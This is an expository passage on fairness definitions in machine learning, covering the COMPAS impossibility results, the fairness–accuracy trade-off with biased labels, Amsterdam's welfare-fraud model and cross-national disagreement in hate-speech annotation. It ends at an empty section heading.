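Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, asks whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group:

P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(D(b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

X stands for the person's recorded features, and D(b) is the decision the system would have made if this member of group a had belonged to b. Finding D(b) for a loan applicant means changing the entry for race and also any entries that race may have affected, such as where the applicant lives and what they earn. The moral idea is that nobody should lose out because of their group, directly or through its effects on their life. To apply the rule, a developer needs a causal model of those effects, which data alone can rarely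 confirm. The rule may also add less than it seems to, since work cited in *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found it approximately equivalent to demographic parity.

Multicalibration extends calibration from one pair of groups to a large collection of them, including overlaps such as older women who write in a minority dialect:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) ≈ s, for every score s and every group g in the collection

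Requiring calibration within each of a collection of groups protects small groups whose inaccurate scores would be missed in a comparison by race or sex alone. But someone must choose which groups to include. No imperfect system can be calibrated for every possible group because, as Hu (2024) notes in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, one can always define a group that contains only the people the system got wrong.

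### The dispute over COMPAS

Much of this research responds to an argument about COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and its questionnaire has no question about race. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 defendants. It treats any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although an arrest is only a proxy for a crime.

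| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS, the tool Northpointe made to produce these scores, was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the tool's precision was similar for both races. Flores and colleagues, academic critics of ProPublica's analysis, added that Black and white defendants with the same score were arrested again at about the same rate.

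ProPublica had tested COMPAS for separation and the tool's defenders had tested it for sufficiency, and both had described it correctly. Chouldechova analysed the same data and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had similar precision for both races at any cutoff of 4 or higher, but that its error rates were unequal at every cutoff.

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates could affect defendants' penalties. In her example, a court gives everyone with a high-risk score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With ProPublica's figures and a difference of ten months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would receive, on average, about two months more than white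 defendants who would not reoffend.

ProPublica's dataset contained an error that went unnoticed for three years. ProPublica excluded people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had a new arrest. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this left 998 too many people in the reoffending group and raised the overall base rate from 36% to 45%. The false positive rates are unaffected because they include only people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's main finding therefore stands, but the precision figures are too high, and the base rates of 51% and 39% probably are too.

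### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova showed that the four rows of the COMPAS table cannot vary freely. In a group with base rate p, the share of all cases that a system flags correctly is p × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. The share that it flags wrongly is (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision fixes the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones at (1 − precision)/precision. Putting these together gives an identity that holds for any group and any system that makes at least some correct flags:

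FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

With a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%, a base rate of 50% gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and a base rate of 20% gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. These are the equal-precision filter's results in A and B. No developer could close this gap in false positive rates while keeping precision and the false negative rate equal in both communities, because their base rates differ. The exception is a filter that never flags a harmless comment, since its false positive rate is zero in every group.

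The identity also shows how much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates follows from base rates. With the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the tool would have had a false positive rate of 27% for white defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, so it applies even before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of positive cases is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of negative cases. The last two conditions are a version of equalized odds for scores.

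The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, then 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are positive, so adding up the scores of those cases gives the number of positives among them. The same is true at every other score. The sum of all scores in a group is therefore its number of positive cases, and the average score is its base rate p. That average also combines x, for a share p of the cases, with y, for the rest:

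p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

Rearranging gives (1 − p)·y = p·(1 − x). If x is less than 1, dividing gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The two groups share x and y, so the left side is the same for both, but the right side differs if their base rates differ. With different base rates, the first equation can therefore hold for both groups only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means prediction is perfect, with every positive case scoring 1 and every negative case scoring 0. If the base rates are equal, all three conditions are easy to satisfy, for example by giving everyone the base rate as their score.

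The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that, outside the two special cases, anyone can find natural grounds for calling a set of scores biased. They did not recommend one condition over another.

Demographic parity also generally conflicts with the other families when base rates differ between groups. For scores, it requires each group to have the same average, but calibration makes each group's average equal its base rate. Under separation, a group's average is p·x + (1 − p)·y, where p is its base rate, and x and y are the average scores for positive and negative cases, which are the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the group averages can be equal only when x = y, which means that positive and negative cases get the same score on average.

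Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a similar limit applies when the three conditions hold only approximately. If they hold to within a small error ε, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, where "nearly" means to within f(ε), a quantity that shrinks to zero as ε does. For example, suppose scores are exactly calibrated and positive cases have an average score of x in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the equation above gives a difference of 0.75 × (1 − x) between the groups' average scores for negative cases. Keeping that gap to 0.05 would take a very accurate system, with x at least 0.93, or at least 0.88 for the COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39%.

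ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* reported these results to the public. The headline is true of a tool that keeps its precision equal across races. A court could set a separate threshold for each race to bring the error rates together, but a high-risk label would then be stronger evidence of reoffending for one race than for the other.

### What a system can still satisfy

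The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) shows that calibration and equal error rates are compatible, although the conflict may seem to rule this out. Suppose the equal-error filter gives A's comments a score of 0.8 if it flags them and 0.2 if it does not, and gives B's comments 0.5 and about 0.06. These scores are calibrated in both communities because they match the share of abusive comments at each level. A single threshold of 0.4 then produces false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both communities.

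This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared average scores rather than decisions. Their condition for positive cases, that average scores be equal across groups, fails here because abusive comments average 0.68 in A and 0.41 in B. Precision also differs, since 80% of flagged comments are abusive in A and 50% in B. A site that acts automatically on flags could accept this difference, but members of B would have good reason to distrust a flag.

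Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that a calibrated score can satisfy only part of separation. It can equalize one error measure across the groups, such as the average score of positive cases, but not two. Their method does this by withholding information about some cases. Suppose abusive comments average 0.8 in A and 0.9 in B, with base rates of 50% and 20% as before. The developer replaces a random one in seven of B's scores with 0.2, B's base rate. The average for B's abusive comments falls to 0.8, and the scores remain calibrated because a fifth of the randomly selected comments are abusive. But the average for B's harmless comments doubles from 0.025 to 0.05, and A's scores do not improve. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated method of equalizing the measure does better than this kind of random replacement. A developer who wants calibration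 and one equal error rate may therefore have to make the system worse for the group it serves better.

Bell and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion by allowing small differences between groups. Many organisations would accept error rates that differ by a few percentage points, and allowing small gaps in several measures at once can make up for a moderate difference in base rates. At the COMPAS base rates, for example, a tool with a precision of 64% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 50% and 45%, would have false positive rates of 29% and 24%. A tool with no gap above five points is therefore mathematically possible, although this one would miss about half of the people who go on to have a new arrest.

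Bell and colleagues tested how often real data leave this much room, using five datasets that included exam results from Ukraine, loans in Taiwan and diabetes screening in Bangladesh. From these they took 32 combinations of an outcome to predict and a set of groups to compare. For each combination, a program searched for a list of people to select, for example for extra tutoring, such that false positive rates, false negative rates and precision all differed only by a small margin between groups. They required at least 30% of each list to be wrong choices, to imitate an imperfect model. The program found suitable lists for 29 of the 32 combinations.

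Suitable lists were rarer when base rates differed more between groups or were far from 50%. On the Ukrainian German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, no list of any length worked. In American data on commuting times, where base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups, lists of up to 55% of the population worked. Comparing smaller groups, such as combinations of race and sex, tends to widen the differences in base rates and so leaves fewer suitable lists.

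These results are weaker evidence than the count of 29 suggests. The program used everyone's true outcome to choose the lists, so it proved that suitable selections exist, not that a model could find them. Bell and colleagues call finding such models an open question. Short lists also pass the test too easily. In the diabetes data, where 90% of women and 45% of men were positive, only lists of 5% to 10% of patients passed. A clinic that selected 5% of patients with 70% precision would find about 6% of the people at risk and wrongly select about 4% of the others. At rates that low, groups can hardly differ by more than five percentage points, but finding 3% of the people at risk in one group and 8% in another would still be a large difference for patients.

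### Whether fairness requires every definition

The theorems create a dilemma only if each definition states something fairness requires. Long (2020) argued in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness. Hedden later extended the challenge to every statistical criterion on his list except calibration within groups. He used a counterexample to argue that a perfectly fair prediction method can violate the other criteria, and that fairness therefore does not require them.

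In his example, each person receives a random coin and goes to a random room, A or B. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The method uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

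| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

Although the base rates are equal, the method violates every one of the eleven criteria except calibration. Yet it ignores which room people are in, uses the one relevant fact about each person and predicts as well as anyone could. Hedden concludes that it treats nobody unfairly on the basis of their room. Its errors are unequal because room A has mostly clear cases and room B has borderline ones. This also applies outside the example. When scores are calibrated, differences in error rates follow directly from how risk is distributed in each group, according to *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*.

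Hedden limits the claim to predictions, and a fair prediction can still lead to an unfair decision. He adds that unequal error rates may be evidence that something is wrong, even if they are not themselves unfair. The rooms in his example also differ from races, because race has a history of oppression and affects the features that a system uses. Where a calibrated tool leads to unjust results, he suggests that the remedy may be something other than changing its predictions, such as using different thresholds or reforming criminal justice.

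The most direct reply to the coin example comes from Viganò and colleagues (2022), one of whom summarised their argument for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They accept that the criteria are not necessary for every kind of prediction, but object that each coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas most real systems judge a person by data about other people who seem similar. They argue that the criteria are still relevant for those systems and that some may be necessary.

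A comment filter that cannot understand a dialect may give every comment in it the same score, the dialect's base rate. That score is calibrated, so the filter would meet the one fairness criterion that Hedden keeps. High error rates would be the sign that the filter had learned too little about the dialect and that better data could help. Hedden's argument allows this use of error rates as evidence, but it rules out inferring unfairness from a gap in error rates alone, without checking whether one group has more borderline cases.

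Other philosophers have questioned whether calibration deserves special status. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't consider ordinary hiring unfairly biased merely because its assessments lack calibration, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) takes a middle position, presenting one case in which miscalibration is unfair and another in which it is not.

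Hu accepts that calibration can matter but rejects the usual reason for valuing it, which is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. In her example, a tool gives a score of 8 out of 10 to people in eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex. Among people with this score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds alike, but for 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women. For Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, the estimated chance is 80% based on her race or age, 67.5% based on her sex, and 70% based on all three together. Calibration by race does not determine which figure is right for her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and multicalibration only reduces it, because people always belong to further groups. Calibration by race still shows that scores do not overstate risk for either race on average,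 which is useful to an auditor but gives Emily much less assurance about her own score.

One proposed replacement for calibration is base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. *Reevaluating COMPAS* describes Eva's argument that fairness requires this, and that weak calibration is not enough. Under weak calibration, a given score must correspond to the same rate of positives in every group, but that rate need not equal the score. Suppose a tool gives a score of 0.9 to people whose real risk is 55% and 0.1 to people whose real risk is 45%. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B get the high score, the base rates are 52% and 48%, but the average scores are 0.66 and 0.34. The tool satisfies weak calibration but fails base rate tracking, because the average scores differ by 0.32 and the base rates by only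 0.04.

Base rate tracking demands less than full calibration, because it allows a tool to overstate everyone's risk by the same amount. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that it is still no easier to combine with equalized odds. For scores, equalized odds means that positive cases have the same average score, x, in both groups, and negative cases have the same average score, y. The groups' overall averages then differ by x − y times the difference in base rates. Base rate tracking requires the averages to differ by exactly the difference in base rates, so if the base rates differ, x − y must equal 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, that again means perfect prediction.

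## Does making a system fairer always cost accuracy?

Every definition of fairness adds a requirement that the system must meet. Many people in research and industry assume that this must reduce accuracy, and there is a simple argument for their view. Among all the rules a system could follow, at least one is the most accurate. A fairness requirement excludes some rules. The best achievable accuracy stays the same if a most accurate rule is still allowed and falls otherwise, but it can't rise.

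The mathematics behind the fairness–accuracy frontier is correct, but applying it to a real system also requires assuming that the developers had already found the most accurate rule, that the labels are correct, and that the test data resemble the cases the system will handle in use.

Developers rarely know that they have found the most accurate model. Suppose ten models score between 87.5% and 88.5% on a test of 1,000 comments. Differences that small could easily be chance, so the developers can't tell which model is most accurate, and they lose no measurable accuracy by choosing the fairest. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) cites work by the computer scientist Emily Black and others, who found that a problem almost always has several equally accurate models. These models can treat groups quite differently.

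### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels do more damage to the argument, because they can make a fairness requirement look costly when it is actually improving the system.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Half the applicants in each group have a strong record. Four in five applicants with a strong record would do the job well, and so would one in five of the others. The most accurate rule is to accept everyone with a strong record and reject the rest. This gives the correct decision for 80% of applicants in each group.

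The employer trains a model on the judgements of a manager who rates A's applicants correctly but marks half of B's good applicants as bad. Of B's 100 applicants with a strong record, 80 are good, but the manager marks only 40 of the 100 as good and the other 60 as bad. A model that knows each applicant's group will match the manager's labels best if it rejects everyone in B.

Now the employer also requires equal opportunity, which means the model must accept the same share of good applicants in each group. The employer can check this only against the manager's labels.

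| | No requirement | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model accepts | Strong records in A only | Strong records in A and B |
| Accuracy by the manager's labels | 79% | 77% |
| Accuracy by how applicants would really perform | 74% | 80% |

Making the system fairer lowers its accuracy by two percentage points when measured against the manager's labels, but raises its true accuracy by six. The employer sees only the apparent loss because its test data contain the same wrong labels.

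The requirement works here because the manager was as likely to misjudge a good applicant with a strong record as one with a weak record. Accepting applicants with strong records therefore still selects 80% of those the manager marked good in each group, 320 of 400 in A and 40 of 50 in B. To meet the requirement, a model that rejected everyone in B would have to reject everyone in A too. By the manager's labels, it would be wrong about 450 applicants, compared with 230 for the rule that accepts those with strong records.

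Blum and Stangl (2019) proved a general version of this in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They assume that the most accurate rule accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each, and that the mislabelling within B is random. If B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule's error rate is below one third, equal opportunity recovers that rule however common the mislabelling is, as long as some of B's good applicants keep their correct label. The larger group has to be big enough, and its labels clear enough, to correct the decisions about B. The proof also assumes unlimited training data.

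Other definitions of fairness do less well. Equalized odds would rule out the best rule in the hiring example, because that rule's false positive rate, measured against the manager's labels, is 20% in A and 40% in B. Demographic parity can fail when people are missing from the data. Suppose records predict performance perfectly and half of the applicants in each group are good, but half of B's good applicants are missing from the dataset. The best rule then accepts half of the applicants recorded in A and only a third of those recorded in B, which violates demographic parity.

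When people are missing from the data, the assumption that the test data match the world also fails. Suppose 90 of B's applicants have strong records and 60 of them are good, but only 20 of those 60 are in the data. The 30 bad applicants now outnumber the good ones, and an unconstrained model will reject the whole group. That decision will look correct on a test set gathered in the same way. Blum and Stangl found that equal opportunity can repair this bias too, even when it occurs together with mislabelling. Giving B's positive examples more weight can repair either problem alone but may fail when both are present.

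*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting, and identifies when demographic parity succeeds there. It also extends the result to any data distribution, provided the most accurate rule is already fair and meets a robustness condition.

That proviso matters. In the manager example, if every label had been correct and B really had only 50 good applicants among its 200, the training data would be exactly the same, but the two-point loss from equal opportunity would be real and there would be no gain. The employer can't tell from the data which situation it is in. Blum and Stangl assume that the groups have equal base rates. They accept that this is not always realistic, and point to evidence that for some crimes groups offend at similar rates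 but are arrested at very different ones.

### Health costs in place of health

Labels can also be wrong because they record the wrong thing. In the best-known case, American health systems used a commercial tool to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. The tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict what each patient would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that this put Black patients at a disadvantage, because unequal access to care means that less money is spent on them than on equally sick White patients.

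Obermeyer and colleagues had the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their diagnoses and insurance claims. Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients on average (1.9 against 1.2), but their care cost only 12% more. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

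The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill, which raised the Black share of patients receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Each swap gave a place to someone sicker, so the programme became both fairer and better at reaching the sickest patients. The simulation used diagnoses that a real tool would have to predict, so a retrained tool might not achieve as much.

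The obvious remedy here is to predict illness instead of cost. A fairness requirement is more useful when nobody can get a better label, as with the manager's judgements of applicants who never got the job.

### What the measurements found

Most measurements of the trade-off treat the recorded labels as correct, so they can't detect gains like these. They do show how much accuracy developers give up in practice, as measured against those labels.

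*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) found that making models fairer barely reduced their accuracy in four settings. Three were projects with public agencies, and the fourth used public data from the charity DonorsChoose.

| Setting | What the model looked for | Places available |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | People with mental health needs likely to return to jail | 500 |
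| San Salvador, El Salvador | Students likely to drop out | 10,000 |
| San José, California | Apartment buildings with serious safety violations | Limited by inspection staff |
| DonorsChoose, United States | Classroom projects likely to miss their funding goal | 1,000 |

In each setting, the researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of those selected for the list who were at risk. They defined fairness as equal recall across groups, where recall is the share of a group's at-risk cases that the list reached. Before any correction, recall was 50% higher for white people than for others in Kansas, and the largest gap, in El Salvador, was as much as 250%. The researchers corrected the gaps by setting a separate cut-off score for each group while keeping the list the same length. They chose the cut-offs using past data and tested them on later data, as an agency would have to. Recall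 became much more equal, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

They suggested two reasons. First, an agency with few places selects only the people with the highest scores, and true cases are common on both sides of that cut-off. Suppose a list of 500 drops 20 people who each have a 45% chance of being true cases and adds 20 people from another group who each have a 42% chance. The list loses less than one true case on average, and precision falls by about 0.1 percentage points. Second, the models may have predicted about equally well for each group. If they had predicted much worse for one group, the agency would have had to select many more of that group's members by mistake to equalize recall.

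Rodolfa and colleagues did not test these explanations directly. They varied the length of the list in Kansas and found no loss of precision at any length they tried, so limited places may matter less than they expected.

More recent results are less encouraging. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) trained a small neural network on four common fairness datasets covering income, reoffending, health care use and credit. They added a reward for fairness during training and increased it in steps. They measured fairness with eight ratios between groups, where 1 means parity.

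| Dataset | Accuracy with no fairness reward | Fairness ratios at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 84.9% | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| MEPS (high use of health care) | 86.6% | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| German Credit (creditworthiness) | about 80% | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 96.6% | 0.55 to 0.73 |

On all four datasets, accuracy generally fell as fairness increased. On Adult and MEPS, the losses were small at first and grew as the reward increased, though on MEPS accuracy rose slightly before it fell. Improving a fairness measure reduced accuracy more when the measure started further from parity. The German Credit results were erratic, which is unsurprising with only 1,000 cases.

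The 97% accuracy on COMPAS is hard to believe. By ProPublica's numbers, the COMPAS tool itself was right about 65% of the time, and a small network is unlikely to do so much better on the same defendants unless its inputs somehow revealed who reoffended. With that reservation, the COMPAS runs show how much the choice of fairness measure matters. A network with nearly equal average predictions for each group (a ratio of 0.95) was 96.1% accurate, while one with nearly equal average predictions for the reoffenders in each group (0.96) was 93.0% accurate.

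The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Rodolfa and colleagues counted mistakes only among the people on a short list, while Rahman and colleagues counted them across everyone. The methods also differed. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each group, which doesn't change the ranking within the group, while Rahman and colleagues added a reward during training, which changes the model itself. The size of the starting gap between groups can't fully explain the disagreement, since Rodolfa and colleagues closed very large gaps in their public-policy models with almost no loss of accuracy. A developer can't safely assume that either result applies to another task, and would do better to measure the accuracy lost on their own task, using the accuracy measure that matters there.

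### Is the trade-off a myth?

Some researchers object to the idea of a trade-off altogether. Cooper and Abrams (2021) argue that treating the problem as an optimisation between accuracy and fairness already assumes that the two conflict. They write that this "forecloses the very reasonable possibility that accuracy is generally in accord with fairness" (quoted in Poe and El Mestari, *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, 2023).

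Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, goes further in a draft paper and calls the general trade-off a myth. One of his arguments is that definitions such as equalized odds already include accuracy, so they can't conflict with it. This is mistaken, because equalized odds requires only that error rates be equal across groups, however high they are. Tossing a coin for every case satisfies it. Of the two comment filters compared in the discussion of fairness definitions, the one with equal error rates was less accurate overall (80%) than the one with equal precision (86%).

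Cofone's main argument is much better. A model predicts something developers can measure, such as whether a person will be arrested again, rather than what a court cares about, which is whether the person will commit another crime. He cites criminologists who estimate that Black suspects are on average more than twice as likely to be arrested as white suspects, though other estimates of the gap are between 9% and 22%. A tool could predict arrests perfectly and still overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend. Changing its predictions to treat the groups more equally would make it worse at predicting arrests but might make it better at predicting crime. Cofone acknowledges that the change might also overcorrect, and it would be hard to tell without a better measure of crime.

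He accepts that a trade-off exists when the measured outcome is unbiased and closely tracks the real goal, and the definition of fairness ignores whether decisions are correct. His example is a lender with reliable financial data. If it had to approve loans at equal rates in groups that repay at different rates, more of its loans would not be repaid.

Poe and El Mestari start from cases like this one. They argue that the trade-off is a fact about the world wherever groups really differ, and that reframing the problem will not remove it. If a representative sample shows that two groups repay at different rates, a model that approves both at the same rate must be less accurate. They accept that a fairness requirement sometimes raises accuracy, but say that this happens by luck, when the sample was badly unrepresentative, and that the proper remedy is a better sample. They also doubt that decision-makers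 always want to predict something abstract like creditworthiness, since a bank may only want to know who will default.

The argument is sound for demographic parity, and it's fair to ask people who want equal outcomes to acknowledge the loss of accuracy. But Poe and El Mestari are wrong to treat every definition of fairness as a demand for similar outcomes. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds however much the groups differ, so under that definition the loss of accuracy comes from imperfect prediction, and better data could reduce it. Their remedy also doesn't correct biased labels. A larger and more representative sample of the manager's judgements would contain the same mistakes, and more years of hospital bills would not have made cost a measure of illness.

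People who call the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy a myth agree with their critics that equal outcomes cost accuracy when the labels are right and the groups really differ. They disagree about how often the labels are right, which has to be investigated separately for each system. The answer can matter in court because, under American discrimination law, someone who challenges a practice that disadvantages a protected group may have to show that a less discriminatory alternative would be about equally effective. Courts will judge effectiveness differently depending on which outcome they count.

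### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

The city of Amsterdam tried to build a fair system, using the outcomes of its past investigations as labels. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the attempt in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). They could check many of the city's claims themselves because Lighthouse Reports had asked for the code and documents and the city handed over everything at once.

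The system, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigating. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher proportion of real errors and save €2.4 million a year. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city defined fairness as wrongful investigations falling equally on different groups.

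Leaving out nationality did not achieve this. When the city tested the first version in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

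The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases in which investigators had found errors counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. The reporters confirmed that the new model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

In March 2022, two months before the first test, the city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had called for the project to be stopped. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with a pilot on live applications in 2023, then scrapped the system after concluding that it was still neither fair nor effective. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

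The failure is poor evidence that fairness reduces accuracy, since the city ended up with neither. The training data are a more likely cause. They covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, whereas the pilot scored new applicants, so a correction that worked on the first group might not have worked on the second. If investigators had been harsher on some groups, the model would have reproduced that bias from the labels, as Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned. The reweighting could equalise wrongful flags as the old investigations defined them, but it could not show whether those investigations had been right.

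Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that developers should address the causes of discrimination instead of adding an optimisation step at the end, and that a city might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. Without Smart Check, Amsterdam's caseworkers still choose whom to investigate, and the city's own test had found that their mistakes were unequal too.

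## How far do communities disagree about acceptable speech?

Researchers have found differences between countries in what people consider offensive, but much larger differences between people in the same country. They give the same text to people from different communities and count how often their answers differ. They rely on people's answers because an investigation can't determine whether a comment is offensive the way it can determine whether a welfare application contained an error.

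### Differences between countries

In *CREHate*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 English posts as hate or not hate. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American collection and 600 from Reddit forums and news channels' YouTube pages in the other four countries. Five people from each country labelled each post, and their majority answer became the country's label. All five countries' labels matched on 56.2% of the posts. One country's label differed from the other four on 25.5%, and the remaining 18.3% split three to two.

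Panels from any two countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. They agreed less about the newly collected local posts (76%) than about the American collection (80%). Some of the local posts are hard to judge from abroad. One called the EFF, a South African political party, a terrorist organization, and only the South African panel labelled the post hate. Among 400 of the posts that had divided the countries, 47% referred to local people, places, events or slang. Sarcasm and divisive political topics were also common sources of disagreement.

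Panels of five would often disagree even if nationality made no difference, so the 56.2% figure does not by itself measure how far national norms differ. To measure this baseline disagreement, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two panels of five from the 25 people who had labelled each post, ignoring nationality. These mixed panels agreed on 81% of posts, a disagreement rate of about 19%, compared with about 21% for pairs of countries. If five mixed panels had split four to one and three to two in the same ratio as the five countries did, they would have been unanimous on only about 60% of posts.

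The two-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It also understates the effect of nationality, because the mixed panels contained people from several countries, whose nationalities may have contributed to their disagreements. A better test would compare two panels from the same country, which would require at least ten labels per country for each post.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate 4,554 English comments from Jigsaw's datasets. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from each region rated each comment. On a reliability scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, people in the same region scored between 0.09 and 0.14, and people in different regions scored between 0.09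 and 0.11. Coming from the same region was therefore a poor predictor of whether two people would agree.

The same team analysed these ratings further in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings were lowest in Oceania and in a group of East Asian countries and Vietnam, both at 0.80, and highest in three Arab countries, at 1.19. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain, but with so many ratings even small differences pass that test. Differences between individuals accounted for about eleven times as much of the variation in ratings as country and region together. *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues, 2018) had earlier reported the same finding.

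Davani and colleagues tested whether moral values explained the disagreement, using a 36-statement questionnaire. Its Care scale measures how much importance people place on avoiding emotional and physical harm to others. People who scored one point higher on Care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect of the country's average was larger, at 0.27 points, but with only 21 countries it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers concluded that individual values matter more than national ones, but these results are weak evidence for that.

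Sorting people by moral values didn't produce groups that reliably agreed, either. Across six groups of people with similar values, the reliability score within each group ranged from 0.07 to 0.18.

### What a classifier learns from one country's labels

Even modest national differences affect the filters that developers train, so a company that buys all its labels in one country will get a somewhat different filter from one that buys them elsewhere. Lee and colleagues trained small language models on one country's labels at a time. Models trained on different countries' labels agreed on 82% of the test posts, but on only 76% of the local ones.

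The researchers also trained single models on all five countries' labels, with a tag at the start of each post showing which country's judgement to predict. In the most successful case, a model's score on Singapore's labels rose from 64 to 72 out of 100. The score averages how well the model identifies hateful and harmless posts. The method sometimes failed, and another model's score on American labels fell from 68 to 63.

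Some of the improvement may come from extra training data rather than from learning national norms. A model for one country was trained on each post once, with that country's label, while a model with country tags was trained on it five times, with five labels. Training both kinds of model on the same number of labels would show how much the extra data contributed.

Davani and colleagues found that scores from Perspective, which did not adjust for country, correlated most with majority ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with those from Oceania and East Asia. They suggest that this may be partly because companies recruit many annotators in poorer countries.

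### Differences within one country

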